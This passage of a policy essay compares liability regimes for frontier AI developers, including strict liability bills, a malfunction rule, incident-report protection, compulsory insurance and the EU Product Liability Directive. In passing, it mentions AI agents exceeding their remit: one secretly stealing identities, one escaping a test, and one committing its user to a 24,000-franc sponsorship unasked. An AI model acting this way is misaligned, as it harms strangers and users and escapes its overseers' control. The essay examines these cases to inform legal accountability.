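Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide how much testing is enough. Weil argues that strict liability also solves the problem of differing state laws, since a developer would have nothing to comply with and would face the same incentive everywhere.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for states to adopt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes at least one of the following:

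- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill would cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. If several such companies contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the companies would divide the amount among themselves. The bill would exempt universities and unaffiliated companies that only build on or use the model, and would void contracts that make those companies cover the developer's losses.

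The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for strict liability: victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies, and frontier AI, like blasting or storing explosives, is dangerous even with safeguards. Discovery weakens the first reason by giving victims access to much of that evidence. The second is stronger, especially for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

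The thresholds would bring back some uncertainty. The bill counts deaths from separate incidents over twelve months. If a company's chatbots caused 99 unrelated deaths in a year, each family would have to rely on negligence or product liability. After one more death that year, all 100 families could argue that the company was strictly liable, but each would need proof about the other families' cases as well as its own. Below the thresholds, ordinary negligence law would still apply, so developers would not know how much testing was enough for most of the harms that people now sue over.

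Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all of a model's harm but receive only part of its benefit. One of his examples is a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers are worth $30 million in total, of which the developer earns $5 million. Suppose they also cause $10 million of harm because a few people use them to hurt themselves. Society gains $20 million overall, but a strictly liable developer loses $5 million and would block the answers. Under negligence, the developer could keep providing them if a court would find that reasonable.

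Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change this decision, because the developer could take the money and still save $5 million by blocking the answers. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would work, and no government is likely to run such a detailed scheme.

The objection is weaker against the Institute's bill, which would leave single overdoses to existing law. It still applies to abilities that can both prevent and cause catastrophes. A model that finds flaws in power station software may help defenders more than attackers, but its developer would receive only a small part of the benefit and could be liable for all the damage from a blackout.

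Ramakrishnan also objects to making a developer pay for other people's carelessness. He imagines a university that badly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. Under the Institute's bill, if the model's mistakes killed enough patients, the university would be exempt from strict liability but the developer would not. The Future of Life Institute defends this approach because smaller organisations have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. It is fair to hold the developer liable for a fault that was already in the model, but not for one the university introduced.

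Courts could also adopt strict liability without waiting for legislators. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued for this a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not stolen data. Ramakrishnan adds that the American Law Institute's latest *Restatement* rules out strict liability for activities in common use. Courts are also reluctant to apply strict liability to sellers, but that would not help a developer after an accident like OpenAI's, because OpenAI was running the model itself. Strict liability may therefore suit dangerous testing better than release.

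Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would cover smaller harms. It would make a developer liable for an AI agent's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. This could apply if a user told an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly stole strangers' identities. The bill was before a state Senate committee when Frazier described it in June 2025. He objected that even a developer that had taken considerable care could be liable.

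Under strict liability, tests that impress juries but prevent little harm would no longer help a developer in court, so it would have more reason to spend the money on open-ended searches for new dangers. But strict liability adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's proposal to address this by combining strict liability with compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages aimed at uninsurable risks.

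### A malfunction rule within negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. He argues that a clear malfunction by a model should be enough for the case to reach a jury, and that the jury should be free to find the developer careless without expert evidence about its testing. Courts already reason this way about ordinary accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody was careless.

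He suggests defining a malfunction either as the model doing something that would be a serious crime or legal wrong if a person did it, or as the model violating a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide would meet both definitions, while one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably meet neither. The drain-cleaning answer should meet the second, since anyone who asks how to clear a drain expects not to produce a toxic gas.

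The rule would matter most for people with modest claims. Suppose an injured person has a 60 per cent chance of winning $1 million but would have to spend $700,000 on experts and lawyers. She would expect to lose $100,000 by suing, so she doesn't sue. Under the malfunction rule, she might do without the experts, spend $200,000 and have a 50 per cent chance of winning. She would then expect to gain $300,000, and the developer would have to take her claim seriously in settlement talks.

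A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. This would give it much more reason to test thoroughly and keep good records, because gaps in the evidence would count against it. Even the weaker version would help a developer decide what to test for, since the developer could list crimes and obvious safety failures and test its model for them, but it still wouldn't know from either version how many tests to run.

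One drawback is that plaintiffs who could win without investigating might uncover less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously, but he expects most plaintiffs to keep investigating. He also thinks it is wrong to make people with good claims spend more so that the public can learn from their lawsuits.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. At present, a customer defrauded by a carelessly tested AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer, because her loss is purely financial. He would require developers to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for carelessly supervising an employee. The change would substantially increase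 developers' liability, but it would also make it clearer that reasonable care includes testing agents for fraud.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more specific standard for agents, based on whether the developer built the agent to check its limits, confirm important steps with the user, be open about what it doesn't know and keep a log. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer could test fairly easily whether its agent asks before spending that much. The standard would help less with dangers that don't come from misunderstanding a user, such as an attack on a stranger's computers.

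### Extra penalties for not investigating

A developer may save money by not looking for a danger, and the malfunction rule only partly changes that. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages in four situations. Each would apply only after the developer had wrongfully caused harm:

- It failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so.
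- It had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk.
- It had no such outsiders and the harm was catastrophic, in which case its directors and officers would also be personally liable.
- It had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe.

The penalty needed to persuade a developer to test depends on the cost of repairs. In the earlier example of the hidden fault, testing and any repair cost $15 million on average, while a developer that does not test expects to pay $12 million in damages. Raising damages by just over 25 per cent would make testing cheaper. If repairs were three times as expensive, damages would have to nearly triple.

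Some of the penalties are clearer than others. A company can easily tell whether it has hired outside evaluators, although a court would have to decide whether they were competent and independent. A requirement to take "reasonable steps" to discover an incident is as vague as reasonable care. The rule about rivals' precautions would be fairly easy to follow if developers published their precautions, but it could make every company copy a costly one that a rival had adopted for its own reasons.

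A penalty also has no effect if nobody wins a lawsuit, which may happen when a harm is hard to trace. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully offset the incentives that liability creates, so he also wants regulation before release.

### Protected incident reports

Legislators could instead reduce the legal risk of disclosure. American law already does this for some accidents. In a suit for damages, neither side may use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash as evidence, although the facts its investigators collect remain available. Under a 2005 law on patient safety, hospitals can report errors to approved organisations without having to hand over the reports in discovery, but patients can still obtain their medical records.

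A similar rule for AI might let a developer send regulators and competitors a candid account of how an agent escaped from a test. An injured person could still demand the logs and question the staff, but could not read the developer's own analysis to the jury. California's SB 53 already exempts the incident reports it requires from public-records requests, a much narrower protection.

Confidentiality would deprive victims of some of the best evidence, which would most hurt those who can't afford experts to interpret raw logs. It could also keep the public from learning about a danger. The FDA's hidden reports on medical devices did not lead to lawsuits, but patients and doctors could not learn from them either. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting only the analysis and requiring the developer to publish a short factual notice.

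Protection would probably lead developers to share more with regulators and one another. It might also help testing, because companies would risk less by recording what they found. It would do little to clarify the standard of care directly, but developers that learned of one another's accidents would find it harder to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Mandatory testing before release

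If the law requires a test, a developer can no longer protect itself by not running it. This is the main advantage of regulation over liability, and it persuaded Ramakrishnan to change his mind. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do.

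Weil doubts that regulators can write good rules while experts disagree about the risks, and also objects that companies would have little reason to do more than the rules required. Liability, by contrast, gives them a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

These objections are weaker against a duty to investigate than against a fixed list of tests. A regulator can require a developer to find out how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack without already knowing the answer. It is harder to decide what should happen after a bad result. If the regulator can block the release, the developer gets a clear answer but may have to wait a long time, as the first makers of new kinds of medical device did. If the regulator only receives the result, the developer must still guess whether a court would call the release careless.

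Mandatory tests would also set a fairly clear minimum standard in negligence cases, because breaking a safety law counts heavily against a defendant. Complying with the law does not prove reasonable care, so the standard above that minimum would remain as uncertain as before.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can reduce accidents by charging careless developers more, requiring particular tests, making developers bear part of each loss or refusing to insure a model. But insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the insurance adds.

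Suppose an uninsured developer's models cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Once insured, the developer takes less care, and expected harm rises to $120 million. If the insurer's inspections prevent $35 million of that harm, the total falls to $85 million and insurance has made the models safer. If they prevent only $10 million, the total is $110 million, which is more than without insurance.

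Whether inspections are worth that much depends partly on the kind of accident. When a product injures its own users, sales may fall, so the company already has a reason to be careful and insurers can add less. Insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because companies tend to underestimate those and may be unable to pay for them. The value of inspections also depends on the structure of the market, because insurers that compete for customers may charge too little for the risk, and some have encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality or hide information.

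The article therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, the few large developers would jointly own one specialised insurer that covers them all. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since one company's disaster would cost all of them. Developers could not satisfy the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The article predicts that such an insurer is unlikely to form unless governments require it. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though he reports that the company did not fund the research.

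This arrangement could make the standard clearer, because the insurer would have to put its testing requirements in writing and could revise them every year. But it would give one private body, owned by the companies it supervises, great influence over when models are released. If it set its requirements too low, developers would have no competing insurer to compare it with, and courts might treat them as industry custom. Developers might tell the insurer things they would never publish, so public disclosure could stay the same or fall.

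### Product liability in a model bill and in Europe

Legislators can also settle whether an AI model is a product and list what makes it defective. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to its bill on catastrophes, covers testing in more detail. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer's tests were reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". It would ask whether the testers had enough time and access, whether they tested the controls in realistic conditions, and whether the developer tested again after a major change.

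The bill would also require developers to keep their test results for at least six years, along with records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If a developer couldn't produce the records, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. That would make it riskier to avoid writing things down. But under the bill, following a regulation or an industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim, so a developer could meet a long list of requirements and still not know whether it had done enough to avoid liability.

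The European Union has gone further than any American legislature. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

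The Directive makes that proof easier to obtain. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's rule but leaves the company to disprove the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows they are likely.

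The duty to disclose changes less for American developers, who already face discovery at home, than for European companies. But it increases the chance that a test record written in California will reach a court in Germany, and countries may interpret "plausible" and "excessively difficult" differently for years.

A company has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the company controlled the product. This standard is objective, so a developer's ignorance is no defence if existing methods would have revealed the danger. That gives developers a reason to keep up with other people's research and run the tests they have developed. Developers have less reason to invent new tests, because discovering a previously unknown danger could deprive them of the defence. EU countries may remove the defence for some products, so the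 protection it offers will vary by country.

The defence also lasts only while the danger is undiscoverable. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it after release, so it may become liable if researchers find a way to detect a fault and the developer does nothing. It therefore has good reason to keep testing old models. A developer that has published the weights and no longer controls the copies has less reason to keep testing, although it could still be liable for defects that were discoverable at release.

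### Likely effects on developers

The effects below are predictions from developers' incentives, since no country has yet applied most of these rules to frontier AI.

| Proposal | Testing | Release | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors in a statute, as in SB 1047 | Moves towards rivals' practice; some credit for investigating | Short delays to complete the safety protocol | More, because developers must publish protocols |
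| Safe harbour for certified developers | Rises or falls to whatever the certifier requires | Earlier and more predictable | More to certifiers; more to the public only if the law requires it |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | More searching for new dangers; little effect on risks that would bankrupt the developer | Later or more restricted, including for some useful abilities | Little change, or less |
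| Malfunction rule | More tests for obvious failures | Later for chatbots and agents that fail those tests | Better internal records; lawsuits may reveal less |
| Extra penalties for not investigating | More, if the penalty exceeds the savings from ignorance | Later when tests find expensive faults | More reports of incidents and more outside evaluation |
| Protected incident reports | Slightly more, with franker records | Little direct effect | More to regulators and rivals; possibly less to the public |
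| Mandatory testing | More for listed dangers; little change for others | Later, especially if a regulator must approve | More to regulators |
| Compulsory insurance | More, if the insurer inspects well; otherwise less | Depends on the insurer's conditions | More to the insurer; little change for the public |
| Product liability with testing factors, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill | More, and better documented | Later, with no guarantee of protection | More in court, because missing records count against the developer |
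| EU Product Liability Directive | More use of known methods; less reason to invent new ones | Possibly later or more limited in Europe | More in court; little direct effect on system cards |
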